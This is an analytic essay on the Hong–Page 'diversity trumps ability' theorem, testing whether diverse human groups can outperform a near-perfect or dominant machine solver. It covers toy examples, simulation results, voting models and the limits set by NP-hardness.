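Page tells a story about the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis, where an ice cream vendor ran out of cups and the waffle vendor at the next booth rolled up waffles to use as cones. A solver that always chose the best food on sale at the fair would not have found the ice cream cone, because nobody was selling one yet. The theorem fixes the set of solutions in advance, and no solver can add to it. The model therefore cannot show whether a crowd or a machine would be better at inventing new options. A machine with a perfect record on a fixed list of policies might also miss a better one that was not on the list.

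The starting points matter because a solver may fail only from those that nobody has tested. If every search began at c or d, φ₁ would always finish at d, and no test could distinguish it from ω. But if a later search began at a, φ₁ would get stuck at b.

Landemore raises a similar worry about epistocracy in another passage that Romaniega quotes. She argues that a government of the most competent might do better than a democracy for a while, but would eventually face issues on which it needed the people it had excluded. Romaniega replies that Landemore gives no proof of this, and that uncertainty about the future might equally be a reason to select for competence. Landemore's argument does not apply to a solver that is perfect from every starting point. It is a better argument against trusting a solver just because it has been perfect so far, since that record cannot rule out that the solver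 is another φ₁.

The value function matters most in politics. Suppose the citizens rank c first, with a value of 1, and d second, with a value of 3/4. If ω still goes to d every time, it scores 3/4 by their standards. When they start at c, it takes them away from the outcome they prefer.

Citizens also disagree with one another. Romaniega cites the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argues that reasonable people judge proposals by different standards and that there is no reason to expect them to converge on one. If Gaus is right, many political questions have no x∗ for a machine to find, and the idea of a perfect solver does not apply to them. The Hong–Page theorem would not apply to those questions either, so this would not help Landemore much.

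## A very able solver that sometimes fails

Suppose a slightly worse solver, α, replaces the perfect solver ω in the pool. α goes straight to d from a and b, but stays at c if it starts there. Hong and Page do not analyse such a pool. The calculations with α below, the group sizes and the account of domination are derived from their definitions and proof.

| Start | Value | α stops at | φ₁ stops at | φ₂ stops at | φ₃ stops at |
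|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | d | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | d | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | c | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d | d |
| Ability | | 15/16 | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

α's single failure is enough to satisfy the Difficulty condition. The same is true of any solver with an ability of 1 − ε, however small ε is. The Diversity condition holds too. α can move on from a and b, so the other solvers only have to be able to improve on c, and φ₁ can. Since α is also the unique best solver, the theorem applies again.

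α and φ₁ together reach d from every start. φ₁ is a much weaker solver than α, but it makes the one move that α cannot make. Someone who could do nothing except move from c to d would help just as much, with an ability of only 11/16. Hong and Page draw the general lesson that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it, and that how differently she thinks may matter more than her test scores.

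φ₁ and φ₂ still form a perfect pair without α, so two solvers with abilities of 3/4 and 11/16 together outperform a machine with 15/16. If all four solvers are equally likely to be drawn, about 94% of random groups of ten are perfect and beat any number of copies of α.

### The most a crowd can gain

No group can score more than 1, and α scores 1 − ε, so a group can beat α by at most ε. In this pool ε is 1/16, whereas in the original pool a group could beat the best solver, φ₁, by 1/4.

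In Hong and Page's proof, the random group's expected shortfall has to be smaller than the best solver's. As the best solver gets closer to perfection, the group needs a smaller shortfall to beat it and has less room to improve on it.

Page says in a footnote that the random group cannot win when the best solver is right 99.9% of the time. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group will win, though by at most 0.001. Page's remark is wrong about the theorem, but it is sensible advice for a manager, who would rarely assemble hundreds of people for so small a gain.

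It is harder to say whether a gain of 0.001 is small in politics. One machine might find the best policy from 999 of 1,000 equally likely starts and end with a policy worth 0 from the other one. Another might nearly always end with a policy worth 0.999. Both would have an ε of about 0.001, because Hong and Page measure ability as an average. But a crowd that corrected the first machine would prevent an occasional disaster, while a crowd that corrected the second would make many trivial improvements. Anyone who would give up some average performance to avoid disasters should want to know both a machine's ε and how it fails.

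### How large the crowd has to be

The proof of Lemma 1 bounds the chance of failure using m, the probability of drawing the rarest solver in the pool. This bound is very conservative, since several types of solver may be able to improve on the same solution. A more useful quantity is q, chosen so that for every solution short of the best, at least a share q of the pool can improve on it.

The rest of the argument is the same as in that proof. The chance that a random group of n members is stuck anywhere short of the best solution is at most

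(|X| − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ

No group can fall short of 1 by more than 1, so the expression is also an upper limit on the group's expected shortfall. To bring it below ε, and so guarantee that random groups beat α on average, it is enough to have

n > ln((|X| − 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − q)

which for small q is roughly ln((|X| − 1)/ε) divided by q. With 2,000 solutions, the number of points in Hong and Page's simulation, the formula gives these group sizes.

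| Share who can improve on any given solution | Group size for a shortfall under 0.1 | Group size for a shortfall under 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 986 | 1,444 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 99,000 | about 145,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 9.9 million | about 14.5 million |

How rarely the machine fails has little effect on the size of group needed to beat it. When one person in 100 can improve on any given solution, each tenfold reduction in ε adds only about 230 people to the group. A tenfold reduction in q makes the group about ten times larger. So a group of ordinary size could still beat a machine that almost never fails, if people who can correct it are common. If only one person in a million can, the group would have to be larger than the population of many countries.

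*Give a hard problem to a diverse team* has a related result for a different and more general model, in which a diverse team's performance approaches the optimum exponentially fast as it gains members. But the exponential rate makes a big difference in practice, and q determines that rate for a real group.

LiCalzi and Surucu (2012), in *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, give a much more encouraging figure. They model each person's thinking as random links between solutions. A person can move from one solution to any other that is connected to it by a chain of links. Even if each person links a given solution to only one other on average, a team of about 14 is very likely to find the best of a million solutions from any starting point.

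That result conflicts less with the table than it seems to. Fourteen people are enough because almost everyone has some ideas. With one link on average, about 63% of people can think of at least one alternative to any given solution. Some alternatives are worse, but in this model a worse idea can still lead to a better one.

LiCalzi and Surucu also build a simple model of groupthink by making the members' links overlap. At an overlap of 0.75, the necessary team grows from 14 to 51 members. If everyone has the same links, no team is large enough. In another version, each person has many solutions that connect to nothing else, and the chance that a team of any fixed size always succeeds falls towards zero as the number of solutions grows.

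Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but call its conclusion a relatively weak existence claim about large numbers of agents. They think nobody can responsibly infer from it what to do with a finite group. The formula above partly meets this objection, since it gives a definite group size for a given q, but nobody knows what q is for political problems.

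The formula is stricter than necessary because it covers every solution and counts each failure as a total loss. If a group includes α and lets it go first, the others only need to improve on the solutions where α gets stuck. Suppose there is just one such solution. If one person in 100 can improve on it, a group of 230 random people has a 90% chance of including someone who can. If only one person in a million can, it takes 2.3 million people to get the same chance.

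Such a person does not need to know the best answer. Suppose α is stuck at the highest-valued of its sticking points other than x∗. If somebody can improve on that solution at all, α can continue from the improved version, and its search must then end at a sticking point of higher value, which can only be x∗. In this way, a citizen who noticed one small flaw in a machine's plan could enable the machine to find a far better plan that she could never have thought of.

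Romaniega says that the theorem really requires a more able problem solver who can improve where others fall short, and that calling this "diversity" misuses the word. φ₁ could be called either "diverse" or "more able", since it is less able than α on average but more able at c. The number of people like φ₁ matters more than the disagreement over the word.

### When nobody can improve on the machine

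Removing φ₁ from the pool leaves α exactly as imperfect as before, but φ₂ and φ₃ also get stuck at c. Any group that starts at c stays there, so the Diversity condition fails and no group can score more than 15/16.

α now dominates each of the other solvers. One solver dominates another when every sticking point of the first is also a sticking point of the second. α gets stuck only at c and d. φ₂ gets stuck at both of those and at a, and φ₃ gets stuck at both and at b. In Hong and Page's simulation, a solver would dominate any other whose checks were all among its own.

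The difference between domination and higher ability matters for democracy. A machine can have more ability than each person separately and still do worse than two of them together, as α does against φ₁ and φ₂. But a machine that dominates each person separately also dominates every group of them. If every member gets stuck wherever the machine does, the group gets stuck there too, however many people it has and however varied they are.

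Whenever the dominant solver goes first, the rest of the group can add nothing, because it stops only at solutions where they are all stuck too. The others can sometimes help by going first, though. Suppose a worse machine, β, goes from both a and b to c, and its partner's only move is from b to d. β dominates this partner and has an ability of 13/16, but if the partner goes first, a search from b reaches d instead of c, and the pair averages 14/16. α can't be helped this way, because it reaches d whenever it moves.

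LiCalzi and Surucu use a stricter comparison that excludes such cases. For each solver, they group the solutions into blocks, where every start in a block leads to the same stopping point. One solver has higher ability than another if each of its blocks consists of one or more whole blocks of the other. A perfect solver has a single block containing every solution. By this standard α, with blocks {a, b, d} and {c}, is better than φ₃, with blocks {a, b}, {c} and {d}. But α is not better than φ₂, because φ₂ puts b and c in the same block and α separates them.

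### How a weaker member can do harm by going first

The difference between φ₂ and φ₃ shows up when they work before α. The dominated pool gives these results.

| Order of work | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| α, then φ₂ | 15/16 |
| φ₃, then α | 15/16 |
| φ₂, then α | 14/16 |
| φ₃, then φ₂, then α | 13/16 |

α would go directly from b to d. But if φ₂ goes first, it moves the search from b to c, which raises the value from 1/2 to 3/4, and α then gets stuck there. In the last row, φ₃ also takes searches from a to b, and φ₂ then moves them to c. The three together do no better than φ₂ and φ₃ would without α.

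Every move in the table improves on the solution before it. But a solution's worth to a group depends on both its own value and what the other members can make of it, and the value function measures only the first. Starting from b, a poor solution, α can find the best one, whereas nobody in this pool can improve on c, a decent solution. A committee does something similar when it agrees on a tolerable compromise before its most capable member has seen the original problem.

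φ₃ does no harm by itself because it only moves solutions within one of α's blocks, so α still ends where it would have ended. φ₂ does harm because it moves a solution from one of α's blocks to another.

This is a problem for Landemore's claim that an extra uninformed voice can only delay a deliberation. The claim is right about the final result if the best solution is the only place where the whole group can get stuck. It is wrong for φ₂ and α, although both always improve a solution or leave it unchanged. Romaniega, who rejects Landemore's claim for other reasons, makes the same mistake when he says that under the original assumptions extra agents never worsen the state a group reaches. Extra agents never worsen the solution they are given, but they can change which solution the group ends with.

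Adding φ₁ would remove the harm, since φ₁ could take the search from c to d. Letting α go first would also remove the harm, at least in this pool. A third remedy comes from LiCalzi and Surucu's model, where members pass on every solution they have considered, not just the best one so far. If φ₂ passes on both b and c, α can return to b and go from there to d.

That procedure undoes the harm and also lets the pair find the best solution from every start, even though α dominates φ₂. Suppose the search begins at c. In LiCalzi and Surucu's version, φ₂ considers everything in its block, so it passes on b even though b is worse than c. α then starts from b and reaches d. LiCalzi and Surucu correctly say that their representation of a single solver is equivalent to Hong and Page's, but this example shows that the two models can give different results for a team.

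So domination prevents the crowd from helping only if people's rejected ideas are useless to the machine. Someone who can't improve on the machine's answer might still suggest a worse one that gives it a new starting point. An assembly that recorded only its best proposal so far would lose such ideas.

Experiments with people confirm that groups can do worse than their best member. *The Task Space*, which compares teams across many kinds of task, reports that team results ranged from three times worse to 60% better than those of the best individual working alone. It is therefore unsafe to assume that extra members can only help, in human groups as well as simulated ones. The bad results are not evidence for the mechanism in the table, however, because poor coordination, social pressure and distraction could all contribute to them.

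### Romaniega's opposite theorem

Romaniega's "Ability Trumps Diversity" theorem also includes a group in which one member moves from one solution, x⁰, to a worse one. At each step, a random draw decides who speaks next, and every member has some chance of being chosen.

Romaniega's ability group wins. At each solution where its members do not all know the best answer, exactly one of them can make progress. The members share this role fairly evenly, so no one member makes most of the progress, and Romaniega regards the group as having little diversity. It still reaches x∗ with probability one, because the member who can make progress will eventually get to speak. In the diverse group, there is some chance that another member immediately reverses the harmful move, which ends the deliberation in disagreement, so the group's expected score is below 1.

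The proof does not establish how far the diverse group's score falls below the able group's. If the harmful member rarely acts at the wrong moment, the diverse group might score 0.999999, which would still be a defeat under Romaniega's theorem. He also leaves a gap at x⁰, because his conditions do not guarantee that anyone in the diverse group can improve on it. Unlike the group he selects for ability, the group he selects for diversity need not satisfy Hong and Page's Diversity condition everywhere.

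Romaniega uses the theorem for a narrower purpose than its name suggests. He argues that nobody can accept Hong and Page's framework as a guide to politics and their assumptions as plausible while rejecting his own assumptions, which he considers at least as plausible. The two sets of assumptions lead to opposite slogans, so we must give up one of these positions. He would give up the idea that the framework tells us about politics. The argument has force against Landemore, who relies on the plausibility of Hong and Page's assumptions, but the weakness at x⁰ makes Romaniega's diverse group a less natural opponent than he claims.

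Romaniega's result does not support rule by one very able machine. A group of one would meet the conditions for his ability group only if its member could keep improving every solution until it reached x∗, which would make that member perfect. α does not qualify, because it cannot improve on c. Romaniega's winners are a team whose members depend on one another. If only one member can make a certain move, removing that member would leave the team stuck.

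The example with φ₂ and α is in one respect a stronger warning than his theorem. It requires only a shared sticking point and an unlucky order of work, without an incompetent member or a rule that lets two people end the discussion by disagreeing.

### Two ways out of the theorem

The theorem does not apply if a machine is perfect, because the Difficulty condition then fails, or if it is imperfect but dominates every other solver, because the Diversity condition then fails. The second case more plausibly describes a superintelligence.

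Like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, domination compares the machine with other solvers, not with the best possible answer. But a machine could meet Bostrom's definition by being much better than people in every domain and still not dominate them, because it could get stuck somewhere that a person would not. A machine that dominates everyone can still be wrong, but only where everyone else is wrong too.

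We can build such a machine within the model by combining φ₂ and φ₃ into a single solver that continues until both are stuck. This solver gets stuck only at c and d, so it dominates both of its members, although it is imperfect. In general, software that could run every search the people in a pool can run, and that stopped only when none of those searches found an improvement, would dominate all of them without needing any insight that people lack.

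Software may be unable to carry out all those searches. Landemore's case for including everyone depends on the variety of people's experience, and much of what a farmer or a nurse knows about a policy's effects may never have been written down. Domination is also a very strong claim, because it covers every person and every place where the machine gets stuck. If one person in a country of ten million can improve on one of the machine's answers, the machine does not dominate the population. However, an assembly of 500 chosen by lottery would almost certainly leave that person out.

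## What the computer simulations show about ability

Hong and Page support the claim that diversity trumps ability with a computer simulation as well as the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues consider the simulation the main evidence for the claim. Unlike the theorem, the simulation gives every solver a score, so it shows how able the best solvers were.

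### The ring

The simulation uses the ring described earlier, which has 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. A solver has three different jumps of 1 to 12 places, which it tries in a fixed order. It moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value and stops when all three lead to lower ones. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues follow a solver with the jumps 3, 8 and 2 from point 1987. Point 1990 is lower, so the solver stays where it is, but point 1995 is higher, so it moves there. It then tries jumps of 2, 3 and 8, which lead to points 1997, 1998 and 3 (the numbering restarts after 2,000). All three are lower, so it stops at 1995, which has a value of 82.

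There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ran each one from all 2,000 starting points to measure its ability, and compared the ten most able with ten chosen at random. Group members take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can improve the result. Hong and Page repeated the comparison with groups of twenty, and with a pool of 6,840 solvers whose jumps could be up to 20 places long. The results are averages over 50 trials.

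| Setting | Best group | Random group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| Twenty members, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| Ten members, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

The result is reliable. When Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings with groups of nine, the groups of the best individual solvers averaged 92.53 and the random groups averaged 94.82. The random group scored higher on 97.6% of the rings.

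But the best solvers were hardly better than the rest. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. Individually, the ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random solvers averaged 85.6, a difference of 1.5 points. Working as a group added 6.1 points for the best ten and 9.1 for the random ten. The applicants in the hiring story scored from 60% to 90%. The simulation therefore tests a much narrower claim than the story suggests, namely that variety matters more than ability when everyone has almost the same ability.

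### Why the random group wins

A solver gets stuck at any point that is higher than the three points it checks. The order of its jumps can affect which sticking point it reaches, but not where the sticking points are. For example, the six solvers that use the jumps 4, 5 and 12 in different orders all have the same sticking points. The 1,320 solvers have only 220 different sets of jumps.

A group of top scorers tends to include several versions of the same set of jumps. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers on each of ten rings. On the first ring, four of the nine use 4, 5 and 12, and the whole group uses only five different jumps.

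Random groups have many more of the twelve jumps. In their replication, Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of random groups of ten had all twelve. They add that only 13% were missing more than two, but this seems to be a slip, because by calculation about 13% should be missing two or more and about 1% more than two. Either way, a random group of ten can try nearly every jump that the whole pool can.

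Even the whole pool of 1,320 solvers often fails, because they all stop at any point that is higher than the next 12. Since the values are random, each of those 13 points is equally likely to be the highest, so a point has a 1 in 13 chance of stopping everyone. The ring should therefore have about 2,000/13, or 154, points where every solver gets stuck, and only one of them is the highest on the ring.

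The Diversity condition therefore fails, as Thompson found for the larger pool, and Grim and colleagues acknowledge this in a note. Hong and Page offer the theorem to explain the logic behind the simulation, but it does not apply to the ring. A random group wins in the theorem because it is perfect, but on the ring it wins because it has fewer sticking points than the best group, about 154 or somewhat more compared with several hundred.

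### Adding an exceptional solver

Hong and Page did not test a solver far better than the others. The figures below for such solvers are calculated from the published design, not simulated. They use a standard formula, which Reijula and Kuorikoski also use as a baseline: the highest of k random values between 0 and 100 averages 100 − 100/(k + 1).

A solver that checks every position averages 99.95, 5.4 points more than the random group of ten solvers with jumps of up to 12. It beats the best solver in the pool by more than 12 points, about four times the gap between the pool's best and worst solvers.

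A solver that checks only the next 100 positions is imperfect because it gets stuck at any point higher than all 100 of them. There should be about 20 such points on the ring.

| Solver or group | Positions checked from each point | Expected number of sticking points | Average value of those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver from the pool | 3 | 500 | 80.0 |
| A group with five different jumps | 5 | 333 | 85.7 |
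| All 1,320 solvers together | 12 | 154 | 92.9 |
| A solver that checks the next 100 | 100 | 20 | 99.0 |
| A solver that checks every position | 1,999 | 1 | 99.95 |

The last column counts each sticking point once. Actual scores give more weight to points where many searches end, which tend to be higher. That is why single solvers scored about 86 instead of 80, and random groups scored about 94.5.

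The solver that checks the next 100 positions also has an expected score of at least 99.0, provided it always moves to the highest point it finds. Its first move takes it to the highest of 101 values, which averages 99.0, and any later move improves on that. So it beats the random group of ten by at least 4.5 points and falls less than one point short of a perfect solver.

This solver dominates the whole pool, since a point higher than the next 100 is also higher than the next 12. Recruiting more of the 1,320 solvers doesn't help. In Hong and Page's own results, doubling the random group from ten to twenty added only 0.19 points, because the first ten already had most of the jumps.

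If this solver joined the pool, the ten best would always include it, while a random ten would include it less than 1% of the time. If the best member went first, the best group would average at least 99.0, and most random groups would stay near 94.5. This would turn a two-point advantage for diversity into a disadvantage of more than four points.

A less extreme solver would also reverse the result. One that always moved to the best of the next 17 positions would average at least 94.7, slightly more than ten random solvers do. It looks only five positions further ahead than they can. Its main advantage is that it checks all 17 positions, while each of them checks three.

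A pool of solvers may add little even to a machine that does not dominate it. Suppose the machine checks the 100 positions from 13 to 112 places ahead, which no solver in the pool can reach, and ignores the 12 that they can. It still has about 20 sticking points, and the pool can now improve on about two of them. Adding all 1,320 solvers to the machine raises the average value of the sticking points from 99.0 to 99.1. Adding the machine to the solvers raises it from 92.9 to 99.1, a gain over 60 times as large.

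These numbers depend on an artificial problem in which checking more positions always helps and carries no penalty, so they don't show that a real machine would have such an advantage over people. But they do show that the original result depends on limiting every solver to three jumps. Holman and colleagues note that the model could include solvers with more jumps than others, and that Page thinks people with high IQ scores probably have more such tools. According to Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Genta argued in 2024 that Hong and Page's results are not robust once the pool contains solvers with different numbers of jumps.

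### Are the best solvers experts?

A solver that does well on one ring has no particular advantage on another, and this would be true even if the solvers' scores differed more. Grim and colleagues counted how often each jump appeared among the nine best solvers on 100 random rings and found that no jump was clearly more common than the others. The jumps 4 and 12, for example, might be in every top solver on one ring and in none on the next.

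Holman and colleagues tested this by dividing the ring in two. A solver's score on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other. They compare the best solvers to the few judges at a California wine competition who rated the same wine consistently when served it more than once. Those judges were no more consistent than the others the following year, so their success looked like luck. Similarly, the best solvers on a random ring happen to have jumps that suit it. Holman and colleagues suggest that the simulation really shows that a diverse group typically does best on problems where there are no experts.

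Both teams smoothed the ring so that expertise could matter. They gave random values only to points some distance apart and drew straight lines between them. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between those points. On a smooth ring, neighbouring points have similar values, so some ways of searching work better than others on every ring of that kind. A jump of 1 helps a solver climb a slope, and a jump of 12 helps it cross a valley. At a smoothing factor of 4, nearly all of the nine best solvers had both jumps.

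Holman and colleagues give these results for groups of nine with jumps up to 12.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between a solver's scores on the two halves | Group that does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original ring) | 0.09 | Random |
| 1 | 0.78 | Random |
| 3 | 0.95 | Random |
| 4 | 0.96 | Roughly equal |
| 10 | 0.94 | Best |
| 20 | 0.93 | Best |

Both papers conclude that the best group tends to win where there are real experts. The table only partly supports this. At a smoothing factor of 3, ability carries over from one half to the other almost as well as it ever does, yet the random group still wins. Expertise in this sense seems necessary for the best group to win, but isn't sufficient.

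The best group's advantage is also tiny. At a smoothing factor of 6, Grim and colleagues report averages of 0.760 for the best groups and 0.756 for the random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts on a smooth ring reliably outperform other solvers, but they still have only three jumps and can search no farther ahead than the others.

Small changes in the set-up can reverse the result again. With a smoothing factor of 8, the best group wins when jumps are limited to 12 places, but the random group wins when they can be up to 24. As a rough rule, Grim and colleagues suggest that the random group wins when the longest possible jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. Increasing the group size also shifts the advantage from the best solvers to the random group.

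On smoother rings, it also makes a large difference whether members take turns or search at the same time, although Hong and Page reported no apparent difference in their own simulations. Grim and colleagues had all the members search from the same point, moved the group to the highest point anyone found, and repeated this until nobody could improve. Random groups won in many more settings under this procedure than when members took turns, probably because an unusual jump gets tried before the other members have moved the search elsewhere.

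Holman and colleagues' mixed groups are the most useful evidence on whether a single able member helps. When members took turns, a group with one expert and otherwise random members did at least as well as a fully random group at every smoothing factor. When members searched together, the group with the expert did better. On the smoother rings, the best groups that took turns consisted mostly of experts, with one or two random members. It was therefore worth including even a slightly better member, as well as a couple of members who searched differently.

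The solver that checks the next 100 positions would dominate the pool for any values in any order. Smoothing the values would therefore have changed that solver's score but would not have helped the pool against it.

### A task that rewards skill

Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the ring differently. They left most of the values random but added a stairway, a series of points with steadily rising values that a solver can climb only with particular jumps. A solver with those jumps has an ability that suits the task.

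The best groups generally did better on these rings, especially when the groups were small and the stairway required few different jumps. Above ten members, the random groups caught up because they had nearly all the jumps. When the groups were larger and the stairway required more jumps, random groups did slightly better. These rings come closer to a real trade-off than anything on the original ring, because choosing the best solvers now brings an advantage that a random choice may miss.

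They also tested a model from Hong and Page's earlier work, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each of a solver's tools reverses a fixed set of them. With 20 decisions, there are over a million possible solutions. When the starting point and the order of the tools were random, neither kind of group did systematically better. When groups kept the starting point and order that their members had used individually, the groups of the best solvers did better, because tools that had worked for one member alone kept working in the group.

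Diversity had little effect in this model because combining the tools yields few solutions. Using the same tool twice restores the original solution, so a solver with four tools can reach at most 16 solutions.

Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that ability cannot help on a random problem, and that neither of Hong and Page's models can properly represent the choice between diversity and ability. This is true of skill, meaning knowledge of which moves suit a kind of problem, but not of breadth of search. Random values contain no pattern to learn, but a solver that checks 100 of them will still nearly always do better than one that checks three. A machine could be superior in either way, and only greater skill requires the problem to have structure.

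### Diversity or randomness

Thompson accepts that the simulation's results are correct but disputes what causes them. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can greatly improve an algorithm, and she regards the random group's success as an example of this. She argues that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do even better. She constructed several groups of ten with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

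Hong and Page measure diversity by comparing two solvers' jumps place by place. Solvers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) get the maximum diversity score because they differ in every place, although they have the same jumps and get stuck at the same points. Thompson points out that one could as easily call the measure "hostility" and conclude that teams should be chosen for mutual dislike.

Grim and colleagues reply that the important thing is coverage, the number of possible jumps that a group's members have between them. Groups they built to cover as many jumps as possible clearly beat the random ones. Daniel Singer, one of the team, defends the same view in a separate 2019 article, "Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability." Holman and colleagues likewise found that groups built for maximum coverage did best of all on the original ring.

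With jumps up to 20, as in Thompson's test, ten solvers can have the maximum diversity by Hong and Page's measure while covering only ten jumps. Ten random solvers cover about 16 on average. But other groups with the maximum diversity cover all 20, and Thompson doesn't explain how she chose her groups, so low coverage is only a possible reason for their poor results.

Singer and his colleagues are right on the main point. If randomness itself were responsible, a group chosen without randomness in its coverage should not beat a random one. Random selection works on the ring because it easily gives good coverage when nobody knows which jumps will be useful.

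This defence of diversity is awkward to use against a very able machine, because coverage depends on the set of jumps, not on how many solvers they are divided among. A single solver with all twelve jumps gets stuck at exactly the same points as the most diverse group in the pool, so it would not need a diverse group around it.

Landemore could still doubt that a single mind could cover as much in politics. But the ring model isn't evidence for the same doubt about machines, because its limit of three jumps per solver is an assumption.

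### When the group has to vote

In the ring simulations, every member can recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, so a very able member improves any group in which it goes first. Voting is different because voters may be unable to check who is right.

Duijf models groups that choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member consults five sources of evidence and adopts the option that most of those sources support. There are 13 or 17 sources in all, some more reliable than others. The expert team consists of the nine members who are individually most likely to be right, and the diverse teams consist of nine members who share as few sources as possible.

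The diverse teams won when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and the experts won when the average was 55% or 60%. This held whether members voted on their opinions or pooled their evidence. When sources are poor, drawing on more of them brings in more bad ones. Duijf thinks ordinary voters are probably closer to the conditions in which experts win, and concludes that small citizens' assemblies should prioritize expertise. This conclusion relies on a rough estimate of voters' competence, since Duijf did not fit the model to data.

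In this model, when members shared only their opinions, the expert team beat the diverse team if its members' individual accuracy was more than about 8 percentage points higher. In every such case, the best expert alone also beat the diverse teams of nine. The other eight experts added at most 1.7 points, because they relied on mostly the same sources and rarely disagreed with the best one.

Karge studies larger votes in which people may follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgement. A group counts as more diverse if its members are less likely to follow the leader, and as more able if they favour the correct option by a wider margin on average. In one of his examples, 100 people choose among five options, and each has a 20% chance of following the leader. By his formula, cutting that chance by about 5 percentage points helps as much as widening the average margin by 10 points,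 so independence is very valuable if the leader may be wrong.

His model is less informative about a leader who is nearly always right. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum chance of success, and even a leader who always approves the correct option might also approve wrong ones. Following such a leader still lowers that minimum, but could make the voters more accurate in practice.

A group that decides by majority vote can be much less accurate than its best member. Suppose eight people are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a machine is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all nine have an equal vote, the majority is right about 82% of the time, compared with 73% if a ninth such person replaced the machine. Without the machine, it would take about 130 such people, voting independently, for the majority to be right 99% of the time.

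## How close real machines come, and whether people still improve on them

In Hong and Page's model, a perfect solver always exists in theory, because a program could check every solution. The model doesn't account for how long that would take, which largely determines whether anyone can build such a program.

### Games that computers play perfectly

The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his collaborators came close to building a perfect problem solver for checkers, a game with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Their paper, *Checkers is solved* (2007), reports a computation that had occupied dozens of computers almost continuously since 1989. They showed that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a program that follows the computed strategy from the opening cannot lose.

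The day after the announcement, Chow (2007) pointed out in *Checkers is a draw* that Schaeffer's team had computed perfect play from the standard opening position, but from arbitrary positions only when eight or fewer pieces were left. A perfect solver in Hong and Page's sense has to succeed from every starting point, so the checkers program qualified only for positions that small.

Chess players have exact tables of the same kind for endgames. The tables cover every position with up to seven pieces (Jon Edwards, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, 2023). A program that looks up its moves in them plays these positions perfectly. With more pieces on the board, it has to search and estimate.

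Games fit the theorem only loosely, because each position is a separate problem with its own best move. But they show that perfection has so far required fixed rules, a known list of possibilities, and a way to work out the exact value of each one. Even among games, this combination is unusual. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of about 10¹⁷² possible states for Go and calls optimal play intractable.

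### Why policy is different

If legislators can keep or drop each of a bill's 70 clauses, the bill has about 1.2 × 10²¹ possible versions, more than twice the number of positions in checkers. The rules of checkers also determine who has won, whereas a bill's value depends on effects that have to be forecast. Even a program that compared every version could choose a bad one if its forecasts were wrong.

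Finding the best version of a 70-clause bill is hard when the clauses interact, because the best choice on one depends on the choices made on the rest. Size alone doesn't make a problem hard, since 70 separate decisions would produce the best bill if each clause did good or harm regardless of the others.

Many problems with such interactions are NP-hard. One example is choosing which projects to fund from a fixed budget to maximize the total benefit. A fast exact method for any NP-hard problem would also give a fast exact method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

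NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of guaranteeing an exact answer in every case as problems grow. For the budget problem, programs can quickly find a selection worth at least 99% of the best one. Such a program isn't perfect, but its ε is at most 0.01. Some other NP-hard problems are harder to approximate. If the common belief is right, for example, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the largest set of proposals in which no two conflict. So NP-hardness is a good reason to doubt that a machine will be perfect at policy, but it is little help in estimating how far the machine will fall short.

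People face the same limit. If a group of manageable size could always find the best answer to an NP-hard problem in a reasonable number of steps, and a computer could imitate its members' searches, then the computer could solve the problem quickly and exactly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Lemma 1 avoids this difficulty only because it doesn't limit the size of the group or the length of its search.

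In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which might seem to be a further obstacle: all search methods do equally well on average over every possible value function, provided that each examines the same number of solutions. For example, suppose three policies are worth 0, 1/2 and 1, and a solver may examine two of them. There are six ways to assign the values, and in four of them the solver sees the best policy, whichever two it examines. This holds even if the solver uses the value of the first to decide where to look next.

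The theorem shows that no method is better than the others at everything, so a method's skill must come from how well it suits the problems it is used on. That fits the results on Hong and Page's rings, where the values were random and success on one ring did not carry over to another.

The result doesn't rule out a perfect solver, since a solver that examines all three policies always finds the best. It also doesn't show that people and machines do equally well in politics, because real problems are not a random draw from every possible value function. It gives defenders of democracy little support, because an assembly that examined two of the three policies would also find the best one four times out of six.

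### Problems that machines still fail to solve

The Hong–Page theorem may not apply to a machine that is perfect or that dominates the other problem solvers. Evidence that the machine sometimes fails rules out only perfection. Ruling out domination also requires evidence that somebody can improve on its answer where it fails.

AI systems are failing fewer and fewer test problems with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. AI systems still fail on many open problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some of the first open problems AI solved were his.

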